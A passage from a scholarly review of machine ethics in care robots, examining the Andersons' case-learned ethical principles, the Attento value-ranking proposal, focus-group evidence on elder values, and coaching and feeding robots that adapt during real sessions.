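In the rehabilitation centre, a person has to notice that a rule needs changing, and can wait until the session is over to upload the new one, so that a patient doesn't begin her one-minute rest under one rule and finish it under another. A robot that revised its own rules would need to do both without people. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) lists continued compliance with norms in changing conditions as a key challenge. Calinescu and colleagues, who cite work by Partis and others on adapting a robot's workflow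 to norms, also treat this as unsolved.

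## The Andersons' eldercare robot, which learned a principle from ethicists' cases

Designers can also let software learn a robot's rules and then freeze them before using the robot with patients. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed this approach from 2004. They and the engineer Vincent Berenz later put it into a robot for older people. The method falls between top-down and bottom-up design, because the robot acts on an explicit principle that a program derived from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

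The Andersons call the method case-supported principle-based behaviour. It starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, a duty that binds us unless another duty outweighs it in the situation. Ross's followers gave no general procedure for deciding which duty takes precedence, but they thought the answer was often obvious in a particular case. The Andersons proposed collecting the obvious cases and having a program find the procedure from them.

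They first tried this in 2006 with MedEthEx, a program for a common medical dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties were at stake, which gave 18 possible combinations. Anderson, Anderson and Armen found that four judged cases were enough for the program to produce a principle covering the rest. Susan Anderson explains in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), that under this principle the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit.

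### From verdicts to a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does the same for any field. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then a series of cases. For each case, she lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. She gives each action a whole number for how far it satisfies a duty (positive) or violates it (negative), and records which action ethicists agree is right.

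Anderson and Anderson give a simple example in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. A patient refuses his medicine, and the robot can either notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or keep quiet.

| | Minimise harm | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 |

In this case, preventing the harm matters more, so notifying is right. The program stores the difference, (2, −2), as a positive example. It also stores the reverse, (−2, 2), as a negative example, because a robot following a principle that accepted it would not notify anyone.

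GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples. The rules must accept every positive example and reject every negative one. The program begins with a rule that accepts everything and raises its thresholds until the rule rejects every negative example. If the rule then also rejects a positive example, the program adds another clause, joined to the first by "or".

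A second case, invented here for illustration, shows why more than one clause may be necessary. Suppose the medicine is optional and skipping it does no harm. Both actions now score 0 on harm, and the ethicists want the robot to keep quiet. The positive example is (0, 2) and the negative one is (0, −2). Two clauses fit both cases:

- The first action is at least 1 point better on harm.
- The first action is at most 1 point worse on harm and at most 1 point worse on autonomy.

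The principle that GenEth learned for medication reminders contains these two clauses and adds a limit on lost benefit to the second. A third clause is satisfied by any action that is at least 3 points better on benefit. This means the robot should report a refusal if doing so prevents any harm or preserves a great deal of benefit.

The program also helps the ethicist find duties she has missed. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in a way the scores do not capture, so she has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

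### How the robot chooses what to do

The Andersons first put a learned principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which they described in 2010. They believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. According to Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, an overseer entered the time for the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefit. The robot used these figures to update the scores over time, so it could let a patient postpone the medicine at first and report him once the harm had become serious enough.

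Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, extended the method to a wider set of tasks, in a simulated robot and a real one. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out its decisions in enough detail to follow by hand:

1. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "refused medication" and "low battery".
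2. A decision tree, which software built from examples supplied by the project's ethicist, gives each of six actions a score on each of seven duties.
3. The robot compares the actions using the learned principle, sorts them, and carries out the one at the top.

When a reminder is due, the robot has a commitment to keep. In an example from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding the patient scores 1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot reminds him. Suppose he then refuses. Liao and colleagues give these scores for a robot with a full battery whose patient has refused after a reminder:

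| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that it will notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

(The other two duties concern leaving the patient without interaction and letting him stay immobile for too long. Every action scores 0 on both.)

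The principle ranks warning above notifying because the two actions differ only on autonomy, where warning is 1 point better. Almost any sensible rule would rank them the same way. The clause that decides this case allows the preferred action to be slightly worse on readiness but no worse on anything else.

The choice between warning the patient and leaving him alone and seeking another task is harder. Warning is 2 points better on harm and 1 better on readiness, but 2 points worse on doing good and 1 worse on autonomy. The deciding clause requires the preferred action to be at least 1 point better on harm and limits how much worse it may be on commitments, doing good and immobility. Warning meets these conditions, so the robot tells the patient that it will notify the overseer if he keeps refusing. If he ignores the warning, the perceptions change, the decision tree produces new scores,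 and the robot is meant to notify the overseer.

The threshold in that clause is −4, the lowest difference the scale allows, so an action that is 1 point better on harm can pass however badly it violates the patient's autonomy. The older MedEthEx principle protected autonomy more, because it required the health worker to accept a fully autonomous refusal even if harm would follow. The robot cannot tell whether a refusal is fully autonomous, because none of its ten perceptions covers whether the patient understands what he is refusing.

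### The test with five ethicists

The Andersons tested the learned principles in what they called an Ethical Turing Test, which compared the system's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's.

The Andersons wrote 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. In one driving question, a driver is speeding towards a hospital with a passenger, and the ethicists had to decide whether the car should take control. Five ethicists answered all the questions, and the Andersons report that the ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%.

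One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the principles had been built to fit. Only about 11 questions were new, so the independent ethicists gave only about 44 answers on new cases.

Answers to the training questions still show that outside ethicists mostly shared the verdicts the system learned from. On all 28 questions, most of the ethicists agreed with the system. This is reasonable evidence that ethicists agree about simple cases, but weak evidence that the principles extend well to unfamiliar ones.

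The Andersons expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would probably raise agreement, but it would also make the test easier, because much of the skill in ethics is noticing which features matter. A nurse isn't given a description with the relevant facts picked out, so she has to notice for herself that a patient is refusing his pills because they make him sick.

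### What a tester can check

Because the principle is a short list of thresholds, a care worker with some patience can read it and object to the clause about autonomy. GenEth also draws a graph linking each training case to the clause that covers it, so the team can look up the verdicts behind a disputed clause and ask whether they were right. This is an advantage over a neural network trained on the same verdicts, and Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming partly for this reason. It also suits ethics because it can work with very few examples.

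Testers can check the later robot more thoroughly because its ten yes-or-no perceptions allow only 1,024 combinations, some of them impossible. A computer could list the robot's choice for each combination, and nurses could review the whole list before the robot entered a home. ALMI's engineers had a much larger problem, because they had to search through events that could happen at any moment.

Checking by hand can also find faults. Liao and colleagues give a second table of scores for a robot that has a low battery as well as a patient who has refused medicine. Charging is now 3 points better than seeking another task on readiness and 2 points worse on doing good. One clause ranks charging higher on exactly these numbers, but another ranks seeking a task higher, so the principle leaves the two tied. Liao and colleagues appear to have missed this, since they describe the comparisons as unchanged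 from the first table. The tie does no harm here because warning the patient ranks above both, but a team would want to know about it before relying on the robot to recharge itself.

It is harder to check whether the perceptions and scores are right. A man may refuse medication because he feels sick, because he has already taken his pill, or because he does not know what the pill is for. If the robot's other perceptions are the same, it treats all three cases identically. Liao and colleagues added a way to resolve contradictory perceptions, such as a battery that seems to be both low and fully charged. But if the robot mishears "in a minute" as a refusal, its perceptions do not contradict each other, and it follows the principle as if the man had refused.

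The scores also contain ethical judgements. The project's ethicist decided that notifying the overseer violates autonomy by 2 and that warning violates it by 1. That difference alone puts warning first, so the ethicist had in effect settled the choice before the learned principle was applied.

This matters for the foresight claim, the view that designers cannot predict every situation. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons write that a learned principle can ideally ensure ethical behaviour even in situations nobody anticipated. The principle covers new combinations of familiar duties, which a list of individual cases would not. The robot also ranks all its actions every time, so it is never left without an applicable rule, as the rehabilitation robot can be. But if a situation matters for a reason that is missing from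 the robot's perceptions, the robot ranks its actions without considering that reason. An ethicist can add the missing feature and run the learning again, but only after somebody notices the omission.

### Why ethicists, and what happens when they disagree

The Andersons take their ethical requirements from expert consensus. Susan Anderson argues in the 2021 interview that applied ethicists who know the field have expertise that other people lack. She also doubts that machines should copy ordinary human behaviour, since people often behave badly. Both Andersons expect ethicists to agree about most of what care robots will do. They think we are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other.

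That expectation is plausible for many tasks. Hardly anyone would object to a robot interrupting its rounds to fetch a nurse for a resident in distress. But patients may not share a judgment that ethicists agree on. Five ethicists could all agree that a robot should report a missed pill, while the people it reports find this humiliating. The ethicists would have learned something about the case by asking those people, but the method does not require them to.

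Susan Anderson has since accepted a role for public opinion, after discussions with the researcher Edmond Awad. She would let the majority decide what a driverless car does when someone may die, because this could persuade people to accept the cars, which would save lives. Since this argument depends on consequences, a patient who wants a say because it is his own body would need a different one.

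Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists do not currently agree. In their 2019 answer to critics, they recommend keeping a human involved in such cases. They add that GenEth can show what a disagreement is about, for instance whether the ethicists see different features or weigh the same ones differently.

This is a good rule for deciding which tasks to give a robot, and it answers the objection that the method hides moral disagreement. But the five ethicists were unanimous on only 17 of the 28 questions. The Andersons keep the other 11 by counting a majority as a consensus. If consensus required unanimity, their own rule would not let the robot make those 11 decisions.

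The most contested of the four fields was deciding whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind. The Andersons say people are less likely to expect a machine to work in this field because it is so ethically sensitive. But a robot that tells a patient it will report him if he keeps refusing his medicine is also trying to change his mind.

Involving a human does not always avoid the disagreement either. If Brian refuses his pills in New Hampshire and asks his robot, Robbie, not to call Brenda, handing the decision to a human means calling her against his wishes. If Robbie does nothing, it has in effect accepted his refusal. The Andersons' reply, like the stops in the wee-bot's routine, depends on having a nurse nearby. When the patient is alone with the robot, the designers still have to choose what it does by default, with or without a consensus.

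Some cases would stay outside the method for a long time. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to the 2019 reply, imagines a very weak but clear-headed woman who has decided to stop eating, while her care robot keeps feeding her safely. Ethicists have argued about such decisions for decades. Under the Andersons' rule, no robot should decide whether to continue, so a feeding robot would need a person on call before it could be used with her.

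### What became of the approach

The Andersons' robot is now part of the field's history. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also contributed to the 2019 reply, wrote that explicitly ethical machines existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. He thought an older person should be able to ask her care robot why it had just done something and get a plain answer. Liao and colleagues had taken a step towards this by deriving explanations from the principle. For example, the robot warns the patient because preventing harm outweighs the losses in doing good and respecting autonomy. The team had not yet connected these explanations to the original cases.

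Later researchers took up parts of the approach separately. Delphi learned moral judgements from far more examples but did not produce a readable principle. The teams behind ALMI and the rehabilitation robot used readable rules but wrote them by hand. Researchers have also continued to draw requirements from ethics experts, as Abbo and colleagues did in focus groups.

None of these changes addresses the relationship claim, the view that some choices have no right answer until carer and patient work one out. The Andersons' overseer enters facts about the medicine, and the robot's perceptions cover what the patient has just done. Two patients who refuse the same pill in the same circumstances therefore get the same warning, even if one is glad to be watched over and the other feels spied on. An ethicist could add a perception for "has asked not to be reported" and weight it heavily, but the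 weight would still reflect her judgment rather than the patient's.

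## The Attento proposal, which orders values for each patient in use

In *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) want the weights to come from the patient rather than from an ethicist, as they did in the Andersons' robot. They propose a kind of robot called an Attento, which keeps a ranked list of each patient's values, updates it while working, and uses it to choose between actions. They build on care centred value sensitive design (CCVSD) but object that designers who follow it make trade-offs they shouldn't make. They fear that robots designed this way would turn elderly care into "elderly management".

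### Whether good care is settled in practice

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Good care is "determinative in practice". A carer works out what is good for a patient while caring for her, within the relationship between them.
2. When designers fix a trade-off in advance, they determine it in theory, before any such relationship exists.
3. So a robot that gives good care has to make the trade-offs itself, at run-time, within its relationship with the patient.

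For the first premise, they give the example of a nurse who believes she has a duty to help others, but whose theory doesn't tell her when to help, how much, or whom. They draw this point from *Moral Theory and Theorizing in Health Care Ethics* by Upton (2011), who thinks it extremely unlikely that philosophers will ever produce a plausible theory that settles such choices. They credit the phrase "determinative in practice" to *Does Ethical Theory Have a Future in Bioethics?* by Beauchamp (2004). Both works are about the place of theory rather than about care.

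These are good reasons to think that theory can't settle every case, but they don't show that the care relationship settles the rest. The nurse might find her answer by asking a colleague, or by remembering the last fifty patients who refused a wash, and neither is part of her relationship with this patient.

The second premise does not account for rules that let the patient decide a trade-off, such as "Ask her whether people may come in without knocking, and act on the answer". The Attento is a more elaborate version of such a rule, since its designers decide what goes on the list and how the robot uses it.

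The conclusion also requires that a robot can take the carer's place in the relationship, an assumption Poulsen and Burmeister do not defend. If good decisions come from a relationship between two people, the premises support the wee-bot at least as strongly as they support Attento, because the wee-bot stops and waits for the nurse.

### Whether anyone could write the rules down

Moral particularists hold a more general version of the first premise, denying that morality is best understood in terms of principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), their most prominent argument is holism about reasons, the view that a fact which counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but not if it would hurt someone.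 Similarly, a resident's love of company is a reason to go into her room, except perhaps when she has had bad news and wants to be alone.

Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, defends the related "uncodifiability thesis" that nobody can give a finite list of the exceptions to moral principles. He criticizes the common practice in medical ethics of making a vague principle usable by adding clauses about who, when and how. For example, "respect autonomy" can become a rule that doctors follow the instructions a patient left while she was still competent to decide. Teams that write SLEEC rules do something similar whenever they add an "unless" clause.

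Furlan thinks this work can never be finished. Any fact may matter in combination with others, and the possible combinations may be infinite. Each conflict between two detailed rules also calls for another rule. He compares the resulting body of rules to the United States tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages, and would rather people cultivated good judgement.

Critics reply that holism does not rule out a code, because a reason may depend on its context in a regular way that a long enough rule could describe. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith add that if nothing in the facts connected one right act with another, nobody could learn to apply the word "right" to a new case. Furlan answers that a pattern exists but no rule captures it. If so, a machine learning program might still pick up the pattern from examples, even though its designers cannot state it.

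Other criticisms are more practical. Principles may stop people from interpreting their duties to suit themselves. They may also make people more predictable, which the philosopher Brad Hooker thinks is necessary for cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research from other fields in which rules often outperformed expert judgement. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, replies that we can predict what people will do without their following rules. That is true of someone we know well, but Brenda has to know what Robbie will do before she leaves it alone with Brian for the first time.

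If the particularists are right, their view threatens the Attento as much as it threatens a fixed list of rules. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) describes an objection by Purves and colleagues that autonomous weapons would have to replicate human moral judgement, which nobody can program if it can't be codified. A ranking of values is itself a very short code. A particularist would say that privacy matters more in the bathroom than at lunch, so no single position on a patient's list can be right for it in every situation.

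### What designers fix and what patients rank

Poulsen and Burmeister do not leave everything to the patient. They divide values into two types.

Intrinsic values are the ends of care. Designers build them in, and nobody can alter them while the robot is running. They include safety, emergency help, freedom, human rights, wellbeing and comfort.

Extrinsic values describe how a patient wants the carer to treat her while working towards those ends. When someone helps a patient bathe, the intrinsic values include hygiene, safety and privacy. The extrinsic values include independence, social connectedness and quietness, so one patient might want to wash her own arms and another might want to chat. Designers still settle a few trade-offs that affect these values, such as how fast a robotic limb moves.

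The robot sorts the extrinsic values into a priority list for each patient. It keeps the list up to date in four ways:

- It asks the patient or her guardian.
- It listens for anything they say about her values unprompted.
- It consults other carers.
- It checks its own interpretation of what it has learned.

It also has to find out what each value means to the patient, since two people who both care about dignity may want different things.

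*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes a similar division for AI systems in general. Training on moral philosophy would set a threshold that applies everywhere, and the system would then learn how a particular community weighs the remaining considerations. Only judgements compatible with the threshold could influence those weights. The Attento applies this kind of division to each patient individually.

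Separating fixed values from those a patient can rank is sensible, but much depends on who decides which are which, and here the designers do. Their choices are hard to follow. They treat privacy as intrinsic when a patient is in the bath, yet let her rank it near the bottom when she is getting dressed. They fix freedom and human rights but let her rank autonomy, consent and dignity. It is difficult to see how a robot could guarantee a patient's human rights while treating her consent as a minor preference.

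### The robot at the bedroom door

Poulsen and Burmeister show how the list would work with a robot that delivers medicine in a nursing home. A resident has woken late for her medicine and is getting out of bed, partly dressed, while the robot is outside her door. It assumes she is awake but has no information about her clothes. She needs a reminder for the sake of her wellbeing, which is an intrinsic value, and her list determines how the robot gives it.

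If she values privacy most, the robot knocks. If she values independence most, it also knocks, rather than calling a human carer, so that she can manage by herself. In the third version, the robot opens the door and walks in because she values social connectedness most and likes staff and other residents to drop in unannounced. Independence and autonomy come next, then respect, then consent and privacy, and finally dignity.

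A person can love visitors and still want ten seconds to find her dressing gown. Knocking would not deprive her of company, because she could call "come in". The robot walks in because it has inferred from her general love of company that it does not need to knock at this door.

The low rankings also misdescribe her. If she has told everyone to let themselves in, she has given her consent, which doesn't mean she cares little about consent. If she doesn't mind people seeing her half dressed, she may think that her dignity is not at stake. A robot that ranks dignity as "least valued" might then discuss her incontinence in front of the visitors.

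Asking residents directly would avoid these problems. A resident can say whether she wants people to knock without ranking seven abstract values. Rankings would be useful mainly in situations nobody had thought to ask about, where the robot is also most likely to misread them.

It also isn't clear how the robot gets from a list of values to an action. Poulsen and Burmeister say that it considers the highest values first. In the strict form of this, which philosophers call lexical ordering, one value must be fully satisfied before the next counts. But Poulsen and Burmeister also say that if privacy or dignity were in the second category, the robot would probably knock or send another person in. A lower value can then change how the robot acts on a higher one, and they give no rule for when this happens.

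### Four experts and fifty completed surveys

Poulsen and Burmeister describe their framework as purely theoretical. They did not build an Attento, but tested the framework by asking people about written scenarios.

A registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist were consulted about the proposal in June and July 2017. Three of the four thought that an Attento would be sensitive to values and give good, customised care, but they disagreed on whether the framework was acceptable. The computer scientist warned that a robot that kept checking its interpretation of a patient's values could become "insufferable". All four objected to the robot providing comfort, although comfort is one of the values that designers are supposed to guarantee.

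The experts also objected to persuasion. In one version, the robot brought the medicine to the patient's mouth. The nurse said that robots should follow the same professional code as nurses and not threaten, intimidate or lie. The roboticist pointed out that the patient might already have taken the pill, so the robot could pressure her into a double dose. The ethicist suggested that the robot could stand in front of the television instead, though the nurse would probably have called that intimidation. Poulsen and Burmeister removed the direct persuasion before the next phase. They removed it for every patient, regardless of her list, so the experts had in effect helped to write a fixed ethical requirement.

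The second phase was an online survey in August and September 2017. Of 102 respondents, 50 completed it, and only 12 of those 50 were aged between 50 and 79. Respondents imagined themselves as an older person in two scenarios. Each scenario had three versions, with a different value ranked first in each. For each version they said whether the robot had behaved appropriately and treated them as they wanted, and whether they would trust its decision.

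| Scenario and top value | Treated appropriately (yes / no / undecided) | Would trust the decision (yes / no / undecided) |
|---|---|---|
| First: autonomy | 45 / 2 / 3 | 40 / 4 / 6 |
| First: respect | 40 / 5 / 5 | 30 / 13 / 7 |
| First: dignity | 20 / 25 / 5 | 35 / 11 / 4 |
| Second: privacy | 45 / 3 / 2 | 48 / 2 / 0 |
| Second: independence | 41 / 3 / 6 | 39 / 7 / 4 |
| Second: social connectedness | 38 / 10 / 2 | 37 / 9 / 3 |

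Each question received an average of about 38 yes answers out of 50, which Poulsen and Burmeister take as support for the framework. But the average obscures a poor result for dignity. When the robot was supposedly putting dignity first, 25 people said it had not treated them properly and only 20 said it had. The robot had ranked the right value first, so evidently a robot can know that someone cares about dignity without knowing what dignity requires.

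Thirty-five people said they would trust the dignity decision, so, strangely, at least 15 trusted it without agreeing that it treated them as they wanted. They may have meant that they trusted the robot to make sure the medicine was taken. Poulsen and Burmeister describe only the bedroom scenario in detail, so readers cannot check what the robot did in the other scenario.

The bedroom answers provide little evidence for ranking. The robot knocked in two of the three versions, and those two earned the most approval. A robot with no list, programmed always to knock, would have behaved identically in both, so the survey should have included one for comparison. The survey also told respondents which value they held, so it couldn't test the harder task of finding out which value a real patient holds.

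When asked about trusting the robot outside the scenarios, 66% said they would need to understand how it makes its decisions, and 20% said they would trust it inherently. Most (82%) also wanted to be able to change how it decides.

Of the 12 older respondents, ten said they were likely or very likely to use an Attento. Four, or a third, said they would trust it inherently, compared with 13% of younger people. Poulsen and Burmeister see this as a good sign for the framework but also worry that some older people may be desperate enough for care to accept anything. Four people are too few to support either reading.

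### The appeal to computational consciousness

The robot is supposed to use "computational consciousness" to interpret situations and choose actions. Poulsen and Burmeister recommend the LIDA model, a partly implemented program based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of human consciousness. They require the robot to understand the patient's context and carry on an internal moral dialogue, but not to have experiences. They say the existing partial version of LIDA is enough for good care.

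They do not demonstrate this. Their main argument is that a robot without consciousness might take "good care" to mean preventing harm and confine patients to bed, whereas a conscious one would understand what people leave unsaid. But a program could understand what people leave unsaid without being conscious. The computer ethicist's 2017 complaint that AI was not good enough for the job is also weaker now. The New Hampshire team has since used a language model to hold conversations in people's homes, and a similar model could do much of the Attento's asking and listening.

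The appeal to consciousness also undermines the proposal's best feature. Poulsen and Burmeister concede that because an Attento is conscious, patients probably could not examine or change how it makes ethical decisions, which most of their respondents wanted to do. Patients could still influence the list, but not the process that turns it into an action.

An ordinary program with a written decision rule would serve these respondents better, and a tester could check it. Each of the seven values can go into any of five categories, which gives 78,125 possible lists. A computer could run the bedroom scenario for all of them and identify every list that makes the robot enter without knocking. Nurses and residents could then decide whether any list should have that effect. The tester could check this part of the robot's adaptation before deployment, without knowing which list a future patient will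 have. Testers would need separate evidence on how well the robot learns the list and what harm its mistakes do in the meantime.

### When illness or dependence shapes the list

A patient's ranking may reflect what has happened to her more than what she would choose. A resident might rank dignity last after three years of being undressed by strangers, because caring about it has become too painful. A robot that followed her ranking would then continue the kind of treatment that led her to stop caring about dignity.

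Dementia raises a different problem, because it can change a patient's values, and Poulsen and Burmeister want the robot to follow the changes. Suppose Brian guarded his privacy for fifty years and now wanders around undressed. The robot could follow his current behaviour and stop closing the door when visitors come, or it could keep closing the door because he used to value his privacy. Constant updating favours his current behaviour over his earlier values. That may sometimes be right, but designers who build it in have taken a position on a disputed ethical question.

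When updating its values, the robot may also ask a guardian or consult other carers, but Poulsen and Burmeister don't say what happens if these people disagree with the patient. A busy nurse, for example, has a reason to report that a resident doesn't mind people walking in. At the least, the robot should record who supplied each ranking, so that somebody can notice when the patient supplied none of them.

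The proposal fits the relationship claim less closely than its language suggests. Poulsen and Burmeister describe the robot as capturing changes in a patient's values and correcting its misinterpretations of them. The robot can misinterpret those values only if the patient already has them. Its task is then to discover them, which is closer to the foresight claim. The list has no obvious place for something that carer and patient might work out together and that neither wanted beforehand.

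### An order that many people share

If most people would rank some values in the same way, designers could set that part of the order in advance. ACCOMPANY, a European project on robots for older people living at home, provides evidence that they do. Its researchers had proposed six values (autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness) and thought autonomy should override the others. To see whether people agreed, they held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with 123 older people, family carers and professional carers. The participants discussed four stories without seeing the proposed order.

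One story was about Louis, who is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but once he lay on the floor for hours and became ill. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but Louis does not. They also want to block his online poker.

Participants generally put autonomy first. They saw Louis's money as largely his own business, though some would have limited his stakes to keep him out of debt. Falls were the main exception, and the prevailing view in every group was that the robot should eventually call for help even if he objected. He could have some time to get up first, and some choice about how long he had and whom the robot called, but he could not switch the alert off. One Dutch carer suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same place for ten minutes.

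This is a fixed rule with a personal setting, and engineers could write it in the language ALMI uses. ALMI's repaired rule protects a refusal for one minute. This rule would give Louis far more time, but it would eventually require the call, which ALMI's rule does not.

Participants favoured resolving disagreements through compromise, persuasion and negotiation, but they doubted that a robot could do these well and often assumed that a human would step in. Some imagined that Louis had agreed to the robot's behaviour before it arrived, and they expected him to keep to that agreement. The researchers likewise recommended an individual agreement with each user, perhaps after a trial period. Much of the tailoring would therefore happen at set-up, with a person present.

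The evidence has limits. The researchers wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between their own six values, which probably influenced what people talked about. They did not tally opinions, and they had in mind cognitively able users, unlike Brian.

Participants in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* had much the same order of priorities, with the same exception. They agreed that a resident may refuse therapy but disagreed about the walk back afterwards. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Staff worried that they would not be able to find the person, and in that case safety came first.

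These findings suggest a correction to the Attento's list. Patients get to rank their values because their autonomy matters. If autonomy is only one item on the list, a patient who puts it low seems to give the robot permission to ignore the rest of her ranking. Designers could take autonomy off the list, place it above everything except avoiding serious harm, and let patients rank the other values.

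### Values in motion

*Value sensing robots* (2020) also describes a robot that adapts to a patient's values, using the names "values in motion design" and "value sensing robots". The paper presents these as a remedy for value sensitive design's lack of an account of good care, and applies them to lonely older people who are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, intersex or queer. It says they value connection with their own community, social connectedness in general, and "no special attention in care". It calls these values instrumental, which is close in meaning to the Attento's "extrinsic".

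*Value sensitive design of social robots* (2025) studied a similar group through 33 interviews with LGBT+ older adults, professionals who work with them, and robot experts. It identified 16 values, grouped them into care, social and community values, and derived recommendations for designers. The interviews show that designers can learn a good deal about a group, even one they might otherwise overlook, before deploying a robot among its members. Interviews cannot establish whether a robot could detect any of these values in use.

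Designers can also learn about dangers in the adaptation itself. Suppose a gay man in a nursing home wants the robot to help him keep in touch with other gay men but has not come out to the staff. If the robot consults other carers about his values to personalise his care, it might reveal his sexuality and draw unwanted attention to him. A designer can prevent this with a uniform rule that the robot does not discuss any resident's values with staff unless that resident has agreed.

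## A coaching robot and a feeding robot adapted in real sessions

Poulsen and Burmeister never built an Attento, so nobody knows how patients would fare while it was still learning what they value. Two other teams have adapted robots during real sessions. A fitness instructor taught a robot to coach runners in a gym, and two people who need help eating changed how a robot arm fed them at home.

### Teaching a robot to coach runners

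In *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot Deployment*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020) put Pepper, a humanoid robot, next to a treadmill in a university gym. It coached people through Couch to 5km, a nine-week British health service programme that takes beginners from short runs to running for half an hour.

The instructor and the researchers first spent six sessions deciding what the robot could do and what information it would have. It could praise a runner, tell a joke, ask how she felt, or tell her to speed up or slow down, among other things, in a positive, challenging or sympathetic style. It had 20 readings to go on, including heart rate, treadmill speed and personality scores. (The researchers later dropped two readings of facial expression, probably because the treadmill shook the camera.)

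The learning method came from *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, in which a robot learned to tutor children while a person guided it. In the gym it worked like this:

1. The robot coaches a runner while the instructor watches with a tablet in his hand. At first he chooses all its encouragement himself.
2. Each time he chooses an action, the robot carries it out. It stores the action with the readings at that moment and a reward of 1.
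3. The robot soon begins to suggest actions on the tablet. If he accepts one, it stores a reward of 1, and if he refuses, it stores −1. If he doesn't answer in time, it goes ahead and stores 0.
4. To choose a suggestion, it looks up the most similar stored example of each possible action, multiplies the similarity by the reward, and picks the action with the highest score.
5. Once the instructor trusts the suggestions, he can switch the robot to autonomous mode, in which it carries them out without asking.

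Every reading runs from 0 to 1, and the similarity is 1 minus the average squared difference between the two sets of readings. Suppose a runner is slowing down near the end. The closest stored challenging remark has a similarity of 0.97, and the instructor accepted it, so it scores 0.97. The closest sympathetic remark has a similarity of 0.99, but he refused it, so it scores −0.99. The robot therefore challenges her.

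The programme fixed the times for running and walking, and the instructor had written most of the robot's phrases. The robot learned only which encouragement to offer, in which style and to whom.

Ten people aged 26 to 60 began the 11-week study, and one dropped out. Participants alternated between this robot and a version that followed fixed rules the instructor had helped to write. After more taught sessions, the robot led 28 sessions by itself. Its mix of actions closely resembled the mix when the instructor controlled it. The instructor thought two of the runners needed different support, and the robot treated them differently, while the fixed-rule version treated them almost identically.

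This is encouraging, but the comparison gave the learning version an advantage. The instructor left jokes, "speed up" and some other actions out of the fixed-rule version, because he could not state general conditions for using them or thought they were too risky to automate by rule. The results are also preliminary, and a similar mix of actions does not show that each came at a good moment, since a joke counts the same whether the runner is warming up or out of breath.

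The robot failed to learn when to keep quiet. It made a suggestion every time it received new readings, twice a second. Winkle and colleagues attribute this partly to the robot having no way to represent silence as a choice. When the instructor said nothing, the robot stored nothing. They had to limit it by hand to one suggestion every 30 seconds, so the robot needed a fixed rule for a basic courtesy that the instructor showed in every session.

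### Changing a feeding robot at the table

The runners had no direct say in what the coach learned, since the instructor gave all the rewards. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) gave control to the person being helped. Their robot arm feeds people, holds a drink for them and helps them wipe their mouths. Users can change how it does these tasks by asking in ordinary words, before or during a meal.

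A language model translates the request into changes to the robot's program, which consists of predefined steps with adjustable settings. Ordinary software then checks that the changes are allowed, and the language model reports them to the user. The designers fixed the range of every setting. For example, when the robot picks up food, its speed can be low, medium or high, and it can wait between 5 and 100 seconds before continuing by itself. Users can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat of the arm from positions that the researchers have tested. A request cannot remove the emergency stop or the weak point that makes the fork snap under too much force.

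The robot also learns a new gesture from examples. The user performs it a few times and then makes some movements that should not count as the gesture. The language model writes a small program to tell them apart.

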